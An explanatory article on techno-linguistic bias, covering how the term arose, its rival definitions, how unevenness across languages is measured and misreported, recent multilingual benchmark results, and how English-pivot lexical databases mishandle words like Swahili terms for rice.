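# Techno-linguistic bias: when language technology works worse in some languages and speakers adapt to it

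## What techno-linguistic bias means and where the term comes from

Techno-linguistic bias is a built-in tendency of a language technology, such as a translation program or a speech recogniser, to handle some languages less accurately than others, so that speakers of the worse-served languages have to adapt what they say. In 2023, for example, a mainstream machine translator turned the English "My brother is three years younger than me" into the Hungarian "A bátyám három évvel fiatalabb nálam". The grammar is correct, but *bátyám* means "my elder brother", so the sentence describes an elder brother who is younger than the writer. Hungarian has no common word for a brother of either age, and the program used a frequent word with the wrong meaning. *Diversity and Language Technology* (Helm, Bella and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the term, gives the same error in Japanese, Korean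 and Mongolian. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) notes that machine translators had begun to list a correct version as a second or third alternative, though the default translation was still wrong.

### Language technology and the digital language divide

Machine translation turns text or speech in one language into another. Google Translate, its best-known example, began in 2006 by using statistics on how often words and short phrases occur, and in 2016 moved to neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. Today it uses Gemini, Google's family of large language models, according to the company's own account, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The large ones behind chatbots can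 also answer questions, summarise and translate. Speech recognisers turn recorded speech into text and usually learn from recordings with transcripts. Lexical databases are dictionaries that other programs can search. They link words by meaning, often across many languages.

Most of these systems learn from examples, so they need a large enough supply. A low-resource language is one with little digital text, recorded speech or annotated data (material that people have labelled for a machine to learn from). A recogniser with too little training in a language may transcribe it badly, which frustrates and excludes its speakers, as *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2024) points out. The shortage can also perpetuate itself. Where speakers lack fonts and keyboards for their language, they cannot easily write online, so too little text builds up to make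 a translator or a search tool. *Digitally-disadvantaged languages* describes this cycle and prefers the phrase in its title to "low-resource", because talk of missing resources draws attention away from the power relations that left most languages without them. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, go further and treat the label as a remnant of colonial thinking. The objection has historical force, but "low-resource" still names a measurable condition, and a definition of bias needs some word for that condition to distinguish it from the way a system works.

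The digital language divide is the gap between languages that have a substantial presence on the web and in digital tools and languages that do not. The best-known figure comes from András Kornai's *Digital Language Death* (2013), which estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the world's languages could still move into digital use. Kornai sorted languages into four classes, "thriving", "vital", "heritage" (documented digitally but not used day to day) and "still". Helm and colleagues cite the 5 per cent as the share of languages with a significant presence online, but Khanna and Li more accurately report it as a forecast.

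The number of languages that technology serves depends on what counts as service. The 2026 edition of Ethnologue, a reference catalogue whose data Our World in Data republishes, covers more than 7,000 living languages. Google Translate handles almost 250 of them, about 3.5 per cent, but according to Yao it reaches 95 per cent of the world's population. Meta has built a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages and says that no AI system had covered 500 of them before, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Omnilingual ASR brings speech recognition to 1,600 languages*. Meta's *Omnilingual MT* (March 2026) presents a translation system of similar breadth. *Assessing Digital Language Support on a Global Scale* (Simons et al., 2022) used a much stricter test, checking which languages 143 digital tools supported, from basic content to speech assistants, and found full support for only 33 languages.

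In the broadest recent count, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) looked for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They found no model for 2,171 of them, more than a third. For the rest, a listing shows that someone meant a model to cover the language, but the model may not work well. Many listed models are multilingual and appear under dozens or hundreds of languages. When Occhini and colleagues counted only models and datasets for a single language, the distribution across languages was even more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for total concentration, rose from 0.910 to 0.966. Their archived copies of the platform, one for each December from 2020 to 2025, show that the gap widened. English gained up to 50,000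 models in a single year, while languages near the bottom gained about four.

Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explains only about 30 per cent of the variation in how many models a language has (both on a logarithmic scale). Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Not every gap reflects unmet demand, because most people speak several languages and use them for different purposes. Simons and colleagues doubt that full digital support for every language is realistic, or that multilingual speakers necessarily want it.

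Coverage can also be partial. *Omnilingual MT* acknowledges that models partly understand many poorly supported languages but often cannot generate them reliably. Such a language is nominally supported, but the tool may serve its speakers badly. Techno-linguistic bias includes this situation because the term refers to differences among languages that a system already claims to handle.

### One idea under three names

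The term came out of dissatisfaction with attempts to close the divide. Paula Helm of the University of Amsterdam, Gábor Bella of IMT Atlantique and the University of Trento, the Hamburg anthropologist Gertraud Koch and the Trento computer scientist Fausto Giunchiglia saw researchers extending AI to "underserved" languages with methods developed for English and barely changed. They concluded that many of the results therefore still favored English.

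On 25 July 2023, Helm, Bella and colleagues posted two preprints that share much of their material but name the central idea differently. *Towards Bridging the Digital Language Divide* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2023) covers the technical side, with a formal definition and measurements, and uses the term "linguistic bias". The other preprint, by Helm and colleagues, covers the ethical side and uses "techno-linguistic bias". Helm and colleagues coined this term because they wanted to discuss the design of technologies, and partly to avoid confusion with "linguistic bias", which already had an established meaning in communication research but which the companion preprint uses for the design fault.

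Revised versions of both papers appeared in 2024, one in a journal and the other at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and both now used the term "language modelling bias". The new name resolved the clash but created another ambiguity, since many readers take "language model" to mean the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Bella and colleagues explain in a footnote to the conference paper that they mean any algorithmic model of any aspect of language, so a dictionary database can have the bias as well as a chatbot. Their 2023 preprint had concentrated on differences between languages, but the conference paper also uses "language" for dialects and sociolects (the speech of particular social groups).

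### What the definition claims

Helm and colleagues (2023) define techno-linguistic bias as present when a technology's design causes it to represent or process some languages less accurately than others, "forcing speakers of the disadvantaged language to simplify or adapt" how they communicate and present themselves. Speakers adapt to the default that the technology takes from the privileged language. The definition combines claims about accuracy, design and the effect on speakers, and each needs its own evidence.

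The claim about accuracy is comparative, meaning that the system does worse in Hungarian than in, say, French on a comparable task. Elsewhere in the same paper, Helm and colleagues use a looser wording, in which a tool is biased if its design leaves it unable to adequately handle the language people apply it to. A system that is equally poor in every language would be biased under the looser wording but not under the full definition. The 2024 journal version removed this discrepancy by adding the condition that the tool is adequate for other languages.

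"By design" here refers to how the technology is built, since Helm and colleagues describe the preference as hard-wired and mostly unintentional. They locate it in algorithms, databases and working methods, and they distinguish it from a simple scarcity of data and from bias within a language. More or better data can in theory repair a gap that comes from missing or poor data, but only a redesign can repair one that comes from the structure of the system. Bella and colleagues, who draw this distinction, concede that the two kinds of gap are hard to tell apart from a system's output alone. In the Hungarian sentence, for example, the translator chose *bátyám* because of how often words occur in its training text, which suggests a data problem, but the four researchers trace the error to a system design that makes no special provision for words without a counterpart.

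The definition's boldest claim is about speakers. "Forcing" implies that people change what they say and have no reasonable alternative, such as another program or a human translator. The definition covers only the moment of use, so it does not claim that a language itself changes over time. The Hungarian example offers little support for the claim about speakers. The Hungarian reader receives a false statement, but the English writer can adapt most easily, by typing "younger brother" instead. A Hungarian speaker reshaping a Hungarian sentence to suit the machine would be a different kind of evidence, and finding it would require studying people as they use such systems.

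In the conference paper, Bella and colleagues define language modelling bias as "uneven per-language performance under similar test conditions", without the clause about forcing speakers. More formally, a system has the bias if it supports two languages and performs some operation distinctly better on a set of inputs in one than on analogous inputs in the other. A formula then summarises the spread of scores across languages as one number. An informal gloss beside the formal definition makes a milder claim about speakers, that the lower precision or efficiency harms their ability to communicate. The journal version of the same year kept the forcing clause, so the term has had two definitions since 2024, both from the same four people.

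The two definitions require different evidence. Under the conference definition, a researcher can establish the bias with test items in several languages, without studying any speakers. Under the 2023 definition, scores on those items establish only the accuracy gap. If Hungarian users noticed the errors, quickly corrected them and carried on writing as before, the translator would be biased under the conference definition but not under the 2023 one.

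The two definitions also differ in moral weight. Uneven scores are not wrong in themselves. Bella and colleagues admit that no technology performs equally well in any two languages, and that every technology would count as biased if their definition were applied without conditions. They therefore need further grounds for objecting to a particular case, and they look for harm to groups that are already vulnerable or marginalised. The 2023 definition includes harm to speakers, so it supports a charge of epistemic injustice (a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers) more directly, but it is also much harder to meet.

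Design also has a different role in the two versions. The formal condition in the conference paper does not mention design, but its phrase "similar test conditions" makes design relevant. To make conditions similar, researchers may have to choose test sentences carefully and retrain a system on equal amounts of text in each language before a difference in scores points to the system's structure. Comparing finished commercial products satisfies the wording of the formal condition but does not isolate the effect of design, which the condition was meant to capture.

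### How others have used the term

Other researchers use these names more loosely. *Surveying the Technology Support of Languages* (Grützner-Zahn, Gaspari and colleagues, 2024), a review of ways to measure how well technology supports each language, uses "techno-linguistic or 'design' bias" to mean that the technology cannot adjust to how language communities outside the West organise what they know. This definition still describes a design fault, but one that concerns knowledge rather than accuracy. It would also exclude the Hungarian "brother" example, which fits the original definition at least as far as accuracy goes.

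Khanna and Li use "language modeling bias" to mean built-in preferences for particular languages within AI systems, which is close to the term's original meaning. They extend the argument to languages that barely appear in digital sources. They compare the vitality of 7,613 languages (the number of first-language speakers and how securely the language passes to children) with their digital presence, and class 27 per cent as "Invisible Giants", which are strong offline but nearly absent online. Their near absence online is largely the scarcity of data that Helm and colleagues set aside. Khanna and Li describe these languages as having millions of speakers, but their method does not ensure this. A language qualifies by scoring above the median for vitality and below it for digital presence, which is possible with far fewer speakers.

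The discarded name, "linguistic bias", is also still used in a broader sense. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), on the use of language models to compile specialist vocabularies, applies it to any undesirable effect of a model favouring certain languages or linguistic features. This includes cases within a single language, as when a model applies the terms of a dominant regional variety to a less-resourced one. In this usage, the bias does not have to come from the system's design, and speakers do not have to change how they write.

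## Measuring how unequal a system is across languages

Researchers can base a measure of the bias on the 2024 conference definition by Bella and colleagues, which requires a system to perform an operation distinctly better in one language than on analogous utterances in another. The definition sets no threshold for "distinctly", so one tester may count a gap of three points as bias and another may not. It also leaves testers to decide which utterances are "analogous". The 2023 preprint had a stricter condition, that the utterances have equivalent meanings, but the looser word suits a theory about expressions that have no exact translation.

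Bella and colleagues express a system's unevenness across languages as a single number, the coefficient of variation. This is the standard deviation of the system's scores in each language (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average) divided by the average score. It is zero when all the scores are equal and grows as they spread out. The division cancels the unit, so a translator scored on errors of meaning can in principle be compared with a language model scored on correct answers. They add that the scores need a true zero point for the coefficient to be meaningful.

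### A worked example with family words

Their figure for machine translation comes from an earlier experiment. In *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022) adapted 50 English sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. Each sentence contained a word for a relative, which the researchers labelled with its exact meaning. They translated the sentences into five languages with Google Translate and measured how far each translated word's meaning was from the original.

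This distance is the number of steps between the original and translated meanings in a hierarchy of family concepts. "Brother" is one step above both "elder brother" and "younger brother", so a translation that turns a younger brother into an elder one is two steps off. The table gives the average distance for each language and the number of lexical gaps, which are meanings that English has a word for and the target language does not.

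| Target language | Lexical gaps | Average error, sentences with a gap | Average error, all 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Japanese | 13 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Korean | 12 | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| Hungarian | 19 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| Mongolian | 12 | 1.33 | 1.12 |

The average of the last column is 0.76. The five scores differ from it by 0.42, 0.38, 0.14, 0.30 and 0.36, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.56. Dividing by four (one less than the number of languages) gives 0.14. The square root of 0.14 is the standard deviation, 0.374. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives a bias of 0.49.

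The test does not quite fit the definition, which compares inputs in different languages, because its input is always English and only the output language changes. Using the same sentences for every language makes the comparison tighter, but the test does not measure how well the system reads Mongolian, only how well it writes it. Bella and colleagues invite comparison with other translators but give no figures to compare with the 0.49. The sample translations that Khishigsuren and colleagues print date from December 2021.

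Khishigsuren and colleagues suggest that Russian did best because it has the fewest gaps. Gaps explain less of the difference among the other languages. Japanese and Mongolian have almost the same number, but Mongolian's average error is three times as large. If each gap falls in a separate sentence, the published averages imply that the 38 Mongolian sentences without a gap, where a suitable word existed, contributed about 40 of the 56 steps of error. That would look more like general weakness in Mongolian than trouble with untranslatable words.

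Bella and colleagues also calculated the bias of five Google language models, using accuracies published in *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (Hlavnova and Ruder, 2023). Hlavnova and Ruder used templates to generate simple questions in 12 languages. One Italian item says that the book and the pens are next to the table and that Leonardo puts the pens on the floor, then asks where the book is. The bias was 0.31 for PaLM-S (the smallest PaLM model in the test), 0.23 for PaLM-M, 0.22 for mT5-XXL, 0.08 for PaLM-L and 0.05 for PaLM 2.

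These models are now outdated, and Bella and colleagues warn that the values depend largely on training data, so they do not isolate the effect of design. The values still show an improvement. PaLM-S answered 66.5 per cent of the questions correctly in English and 23.4 per cent in Swahili, while PaLM 2 answered 98.1 per cent correctly in English and 83.9 per cent in Swahili.

### Faults in the measure

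The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, depends on whether a tester reports accuracy or error rates. Suppose a system answers 95 per cent of questions correctly in one language and 90 per cent in another. The coefficient is about 0.04 for these accuracy rates but about 0.47 for the corresponding error rates of 5 and 10 per cent. The standard deviation is 3.5 points in both cases, but the mean is 92.5 per cent for accuracy and 7.5 per cent for errors.

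Google Translate's score of 0.49 was computed from errors and PaLM 2's 0.05 from correct answers, so the two scores do not show that Google Translate was ten times as uneven. The choice between errors and correct answers can even reverse a ranking. When the scores are computed from the accuracies that Hlavnova and Ruder published, PaLM 2 has the lowest bias of the five models and PaLM-S the highest. If those accuracies are converted to error rates, PaLM 2 scores 0.66 and PaLM-S 0.21, so PaLM 2 looks far more biased.

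The accuracy gap and the ratio of error rates can rank two systems in opposite orders, and both orders describe something real. From PaLM-S to PaLM 2, the accuracy gap between English and Swahili fell from 43 points to 14. But a Swahili speaker got wrong answers about 2.3 times as often as an English speaker with PaLM-S, and more than eight times as often with PaLM 2. Nearly everyone was better off with PaLM 2, but the remaining errors were more concentrated in Swahili.

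Bella and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 preprint by using the plain standard deviation, which is the same for accuracies as for error rates. Because the two papers use different measures, the kinship test has a bias of 0.374 in the preprint and 0.49 in the conference paper, on identical data, and the figures for lexical databases differ too. However, the plain standard deviation keeps the unit of the scores, so a bias measured in steps in a hierarchy of concepts cannot be compared with one measured in percentage points.

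When the scores are errors, dividing by the average can also make the bias rise as a system improves. If Google Translate had cut its average error by 0.3 steps in each of the five languages, all users would have gained equally, but the bias would have risen from 0.49 to 0.81.

A system that is equally bad in every language scores zero. A system that supports only one language cannot have the bias, because the definition needs a pair of languages (the formula gives zero divided by zero). An English-only chatbot therefore counts as unbiased, while a translator becomes more biased if it adds Mongolian and handles it badly. A company that cared only about this figure could improve it by dropping its weakest languages. A tester can also lower the figure by accident through the choice of languages. The kinship test would have given a bias of 0.11 if it had covered only Korean, Hungarian and Mongolian,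 the three languages with the largest errors.

The coefficient also does not show which languages a system handles better or worse. A translator that worked best in Mongolian and worst in Russian could have the same coefficient as the real one. Bella and colleagues object to the bias chiefly where it harms groups that are already marginalised, which the coefficient does not measure.

### Other ways to measure the gap

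Benchmark reports often give a language's gap to English in percentage points. The gap shows which of the two languages the system does better in, and its size is the same whether it is calculated from accuracy or error rates. Using it treats English as the right baseline, which is usually but not always correct. For example, in *XLGoBench* (2026), a set of algorithmic puzzles in English and six other languages, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did better in Chinese than in English on one task.

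The gap in points between languages can widen while the ratio between them becomes more equal. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and calendars, in English and ten other languages. Among four Qwen 3.5 models, the gap between English and the other languages grew from 8.1 points for the weakest model to 12.7 for the strongest, and Caciolai and colleagues conclude that it does not close with scale. Their published averages imply, however, that the success rate outside English rose from about 55 to about 60 per cent of the English rate, so whether larger models are more equal depends on the measure used.

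*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) uses Portuguese as a second baseline to separate the drop in performance outside English from the further drop in languages with fewer resources. Five models from different laboratories answered the same questions about the same articles in up to 18 languages. After subtracting the Portuguese baseline, the average gap was 0.016 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.013 to 0.020). The design answers this narrow question well, but it hides whatever Portuguese speakers lose, and an average across languages gives little information about the worst case.

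A tester who cares about the worst case can report only the score of the worst-served language. Improvements in a well-served language such as French then don't raise the score. However, one badly translated test, or the decision to include one more small language, can change the score sharply.

A system's average performance across languages depends on how much weight each language gets. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) converts each language's score into a "utility" by dividing it by the best possible score, or by the best score in any language if there is no natural maximum. It then averages the utilities in two ways. The demographic average weights each language by its number of speakers, and the linguistic average weights all languages equally. If one language has 90 million speakers and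 a utility of 0.9, and another has 10 million speakers and a utility of 0.5, the demographic average is 0.86 and the linguistic average is 0.70.

A measure of inequality can weight languages by their number of speakers, weight them all equally, or use an exponent on the number of speakers to set a weighting in between. The choice affects which languages become priorities for further work. Blasi and colleagues found that weighting purely by speakers favours languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, an intermediate weighting favours languages such as Amharic, Bambara and Yoruba, and equal weights favour small languages such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

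*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) applied these weightings to results that researchers had submitted for 62 languages. It gave a score of zero to every language without a result, so the average for finding names in text was 0.449 when weighted by speakers but 0.007 when all languages counted equally. It also counted missing results as zero when calculating the Gini coefficient, which was 0.992 for finding names and 0.999 for translation across 6,671 languages.

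Figures so close to the maximum mostly measure coverage, and they would hardly change if a system improved greatly in the languages it already supports. The list of the most under-served languages included Portuguese, which composite multilingual benchmarks had overlooked. Portuguese speakers may not have been badly served, since this scheme treats a missing test the same as a failing system.

Techno-linguistic bias concerns languages that a system claims to support, and the most informative way to report it is a table of scores for each language. Readers can use the table to compute any of these summaries, including the coefficient of variation, which does not show the individual scores.

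### What spoils a comparison

All these measures assume that the tests are equally hard in every language. Researchers usually try to ensure this with a parallel test set, which contains the same items in several languages and is usually translated from English. But translation can change the task. One of the agent tasks in *OmnilingualGAIA2* concerned calendar events "whose titles begin with 'Research'". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions mistranslated "titles" as job titles. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the task in all three attempts in English and Indonesian, but never in the other three languages.

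Caciolai and colleagues estimated how much of the accuracy gap between languages came from faults in the test rather than the model. They used an AI agent to sort failed runs of Claude Opus 4.7 by cause, and five human annotators agreed with its verdict on 128 of 140 cases. About 55 per cent of the gap came from failures by the model, 35 per cent from translation defects and 10 per cent from grading mistakes. The test set was machine-translated and only partly checked by experts, so a professionally translated set may have fewer defects. Even so, readers of a paper that reports only raw gaps cannot tell how much of them comes from the test.

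Even a perfectly translated test can be a poor one if its questions come from another country. MMLU, a widely used English exam for language models, includes questions on United States history and law. In a Yoruba translation, these questions test knowledge of a foreign country as well as command of the language. In *DeepSEA*, a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point to other collections, such as INCLUDE and Global-PIQA, that gather questions from the regions where people speak each language. Local questions are fairer to the culture, but they differ between languages, so a lower score in one language may only mean that its questions were harder.

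An easy test can make a system look equally good in every language when it is not. At the easiest levels of *XLGoBench*, models scored nearly 100 per cent in every language, and gaps appeared only at intermediate difficulty.

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is especially unreliable for comparing languages because developers usually calculate it per token. A token is a piece of text the model handles as one unit, and the number of tokens per word varies by language. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 64 in each of two languages. If the word is a single token in the first language, the perplexity is 64. If it is three tokens in the second, each with a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity is only 4, even though the model predicts the word equally well (4 × 4 × 4 = 64).

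*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) recommends calculating such figures per character, per byte (a unit of computer storage) or per meaningful part of a word. Its review of earlier work found that differences between languages shrink substantially when researchers control for how a system splits and stores text. Counting by byte also distorts the comparison, because standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic letter and three for a Chinese character. A system can also have low perplexity and still perform poorly on actual tasks, particularly in low-resource languages.

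Translation scores have similar problems. BLEU, for decades the standard automatic score, counts how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference translation. Bella and colleagues point out that it does not measure whether the meanings match. In a language with many word endings, one wrong ending can lower the score as much as a wrong word. Another common score, METEOR, accepts synonyms, but they say it does so only in English.

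The word error rate, a common score for speech recognisers, has the same problem with long inflected words. In languages written without spaces, such as Thai, the tester must also first decide where words end. Newer methods use a language model as the judge, but studies reviewed by Caciolai and colleagues found that these models' judgments match people's less closely in lower-resource languages.

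Even a simple question-answering score can mislead. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 73.8 in English, well below comparable models, on a reading test that required answers copied from the passage. Han and colleagues found that it often paraphrased instead, so part of its low score in every language comes from not following the instructions.

### How large the gap is now

The gap has nearly closed for the strongest models in many languages on exam questions and school mathematics. Han and colleagues tested models in English and 12 Southeast Asian languages, using professional translators to supply the missing versions. They divided the 12 languages into four with more resources (Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino) and eight with fewer, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Javanese. The table gives the average scores of three models. The mathematics and science scores are percentages of correct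 answers, and the reading scores measure overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Test | English | Four high-resource languages | Eight low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Mathematics | 99.2 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| | Science | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.1 |
| | Reading | 87.9 | 85.2 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mathematics | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| | Science | 79.2 | 76.2 | 71.5 |
| | Reading | 85.5 | 79.9 | 73.9 |
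| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics | 93.2 | 78.3 | 36.2 |
| | Science | 68.2 | 61.3 | 49.2 |
| | Reading | 71.9 | 48.5 | 37.9 |

All five commercial models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored lower in the low-resource languages than in English, by less than four points in mathematics, less than three in science, and six to eight in reading. The small open model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 57 points lower in mathematics. It is an older model, so its score should not be taken to represent open models in general, but people who need a free system that runs on modest hardware may depend on models of its size.

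Even for the best model, the gap between languages looks larger when measured by the ratio of errors than by accuracy. The mathematics test has 250 questions in each language, and Gemini 3.7 Flash got two wrong in English and an average of nine wrong in each low-resource language. The gap in accuracy, 99.2% against 96.4%, could be called "nearly closed", but the model made 4.5 times as many errors in the low-resource languages. The difference is only seven questions, and some of the errors may come from faults in the translated questions.

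Companies' own figures show a similar pattern, with more languages far behind English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports how several of its models from 2024 and 2025 scored on a professionally translated version of MMLU, as a percentage of each model's English score. The strongest model reached 96.7 per cent in Hindi, 89.5 in Swahili and 78.9 in Yoruba. The weakest reached 80.1, 64.7 and 46.1. On a related test, Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in spring 2026 with 93.2 per cent. That score is an average across languages including English, Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, so the model could still do worse in any one of them.

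The newest system cards, the reports that companies publish with their models, don't always include multilingual results. Caciolai and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking had none, and that evaluations of leading models outside English, where they exist, are mostly question-answering tests.

The differences are larger in translation. In *M-GATE* (2026), GPT-5.5's normalised scores on a set of hard texts were 0.88 for Maltese, 0.67 for Kinyarwanda, 0.65 for Fijian and 0.64 for Quechua. The number of speakers does not explain this order, since Quechua has several million speakers and Maltese about half a million. Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which publishes large amounts of translated text, and this may well explain part of its lead.

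The low scores are rising quickly, though. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.38 for Fijian and 0.85 for Maltese, and the later Claude Fable 5 scored 0.62 and 0.92. The gap between the two languages narrowed from 0.47 to 0.30.

*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that no model was best at every task. GPT-5.4 was best at translation, Claude Opus 4.6 at writing correct code from instructions in many languages, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at generating text in the hardest languages. Models differed most in the hardest low-resource languages, where developers' claims to support a language were also least predictive of how well the model worked. The bias is therefore a property of a system on a particular task, as the formal definition implies, and a single figure for a whole model would hide most of it.

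In a broad 2021 comparison, Blasi and colleagues found published results on speech synthesis, which turns text into spoken words, for more than 630 languages. For the vast majority, the quality was about half that of the best English system. Speech technology has since expanded to many more languages, and Meta's speech recogniser covers more than 1,600, but the number of languages covered doesn't measure the error rate in each one.

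In recent tests of the strongest models, the gap between English and other languages is widest when the system has to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In the agent tests by Caciolai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 82.7 per cent of tasks in English and an average of 73.6 per cent in the other ten languages. A task counted as complete if any of three attempts succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 62.2 to 53.4 per cent, and the open model Qwen 3.6 35B fell from 56.6 to 38.2 per cent.

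Claude Opus 4.7 scored 17.5 points lower outside English when counting only tasks it completed on all three attempts, so in other languages it often found the solution, but less consistently. It lost 12 points on tasks with ambiguous instructions, but under three on tasks that required adapting to changes. Translation defects inflate all these gaps to some extent.

None of the ten languages is low-resource in the usual sense. They include German, French and Spanish, and the largest losses were in Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi, each with more than 100 million speakers.

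## Words that have no counterpart in another language

The Hungarian mistranslation of "brother" arose because everyday Hungarian has separate words for older and younger brothers and everyday English does not. Bella and colleagues call such differences linguistic diversity, a phrase that usually refers to the number and variety of the world's languages. In their sense, it exists between two languages when one can express an idea concisely and the other cannot, so that speakers of the second must put the idea another way, if they can express it at all. Their definition covers grammar as well as vocabulary. In many Native American and Australasian languages, for example, people cannot say "mother" or "head" without a possessor, as in "my mother" or "your head".

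### Lexical gaps

Most of the evidence concerns lexical gaps, meanings that one language has a word for and another does not. Many of the clearest cases are family words. The Māori word *teina* refers to a sibling of the speaker's own sex and also shows which of the two is older. Bella and colleagues translate it as "elder brother" when a man says it and "elder sister" when a woman does, although it usually means the younger sibling (the elder is *tuakana*). Either way, an English translator needs two words and has to know whether the speaker is a man or a woman.

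*Representing interlingual meaning in lexical databases* (Giunchiglia, Bella and colleagues, 2023) compares English with eight other languages, six of which have no exact equivalent of "cousin". Chinese has eight words for cousins, which distinguish older from younger, male from female and the mother's side from the father's. Hindi also has eight, but instead of age it distinguishes the children of a parent's brother from those of a parent's sister. Tamil and Malayalam, spoken in South India, make all four distinctions and have 16 words. Giunchiglia and colleagues add that many South Indians regard vagueness about family relations as unacceptable, so a wrong or missing distinction can be a social mistake as well as a loss of detail.

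Swahili has *mchele* for uncooked rice and *wali* for cooked rice, but no general word for rice. Japanese also has separate words, *kome* and *gohan*, while English speakers use "rice" for both.

The number of gaps in a language depends on what counts as a word. Linguists often use a strict test, under which a meaning is a gap unless a single, indivisible word expresses it. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) also requires a single word, because people disagree about which phrases are fixed. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren and colleagues) accepts established phrases too. Under its test, English has no gap for "elder brother" but has one for "father's elder brother", which is a free combination of words. It does not count words that only specialists know, such as "nibling" for a niece or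 nephew. English has more gaps under the strict test than under the looser one, although its speakers can express the same meanings either way.

### How an English pivot merges words

A multilingual lexical database has to record which words match across languages. Linking every pair of languages directly quickly becomes unmanageable, since nine languages would need 72 one-way dictionaries and 100 would need 9,900. Most databases therefore link every language to a single set of meanings, called a pivot. Many use Princeton WordNet, an English database that groups words with the same meaning and contains roughly 100,000 meanings. It is a practical choice because no similar resource covers as many.

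The pivot works only if every link to it means "has the same meaning as". If a Swahili word equals an English meaning and a Japanese word equals the same English meaning, the database treats the Swahili and Japanese words as equal too. Rice shows how this goes wrong:

1. An editor looks for an English meaning to match *mchele*, uncooked rice. WordNet has no such meaning, so the editor links the word to "rice".
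2. The editor links *wali*, cooked rice, to "rice" as well. The two Swahili words now look like synonyms.
3. Another editor links the Japanese *kome* and *gohan* to "rice" for the same reason.
4. A user asks for the Japanese equivalent of *mchele*. The database goes from *mchele* to "rice", then to every Japanese word linked to "rice", and returns *kome* and *gohan* as equally good answers.

Two of the four possible pairings are wrong, even though Swahili and Japanese make the same distinction and a direct Swahili-Japanese dictionary would have matched the words correctly. Adding more Swahili or Japanese words would not help, since every new word for a kind of rice that English does not name would also map to "rice". To separate the words, the designers would have to let the pivot include meanings that English has no word for. This is one of the clearest cases of a fault in a technology's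 structure rather than in its data.

The same design links all eight Chinese words for cousins to "cousin". A Chinese reader who looks them up finds eight apparent synonyms, and the links don't show that each is more specific than the English word.

### The coverage test

Giunchiglia and colleagues tested how much of this information different databases could hold. They chose 32 concepts to do with family, rice, horses and rivers, and asked native speakers of nine languages how their language expresses each one. The languages were English, French, Italian, Chinese, Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam, Hungarian and Mongolian. The 288 combinations of concept and language yielded 160 words and 128 gaps.

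They then listed every correct link between these items, 1,959 in all. Of these, 431 joined words with the same meaning, 1,139 joined a broader word to a narrower one, and 389 recorded that a meaning had no word in another language. For each link, they judged by hand whether a database's design could represent it, not whether the database contained it, so a database with few words could still score well.

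Bella and colleagues later used the same data to calculate coverage for each language and the resulting bias, measured as the coefficient of variation. The table combines both sets of results.

| Database | Pivot | Share of all links covered | Coverage by language | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Multilingual Wordnet | English meanings | 55.4% | 68% for English, 49–51% for Asian languages | 0.120 |
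| IndoWordNet | Hindi meanings | 69.4% | 75–76% for Indian languages, 59–68% for others | 0.079 |
| BabelNet | Shared hierarchy of meanings | 80.1% | 77–83% | 0.031 |
| Open Multilingual Wordnet, second version | Shared list of meanings | 88.9% | 86–92% | 0.023 |

The first Open Multilingual Wordnet did worst because English has words for only 18 of the 32 concepts. For example, it cannot link the French *fleuve* to the Hungarian *folyam*, which both mean a particularly large river, because English has no single word for one. IndoWordNet has the same problem because it links words through Hindi. Tamil and Malayalam each have a word for a mother's sister's elder daughter, but Hindi does not, so the database can only record both as kinds of a broader Hindi word. This shows that the problem comes from using any one language as the pivot. IndoWordNet covers only languages of India, and the test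 applied its design to the other languages as a thought experiment.

BabelNet and the second Open Multilingual Wordnet can add meanings from any language. BabelNet lost points only because it cannot mark when a language has no word for a meaning. The second Open Multilingual Wordnet can mark these gaps but cannot always connect a broad word in one language to narrower words in another.

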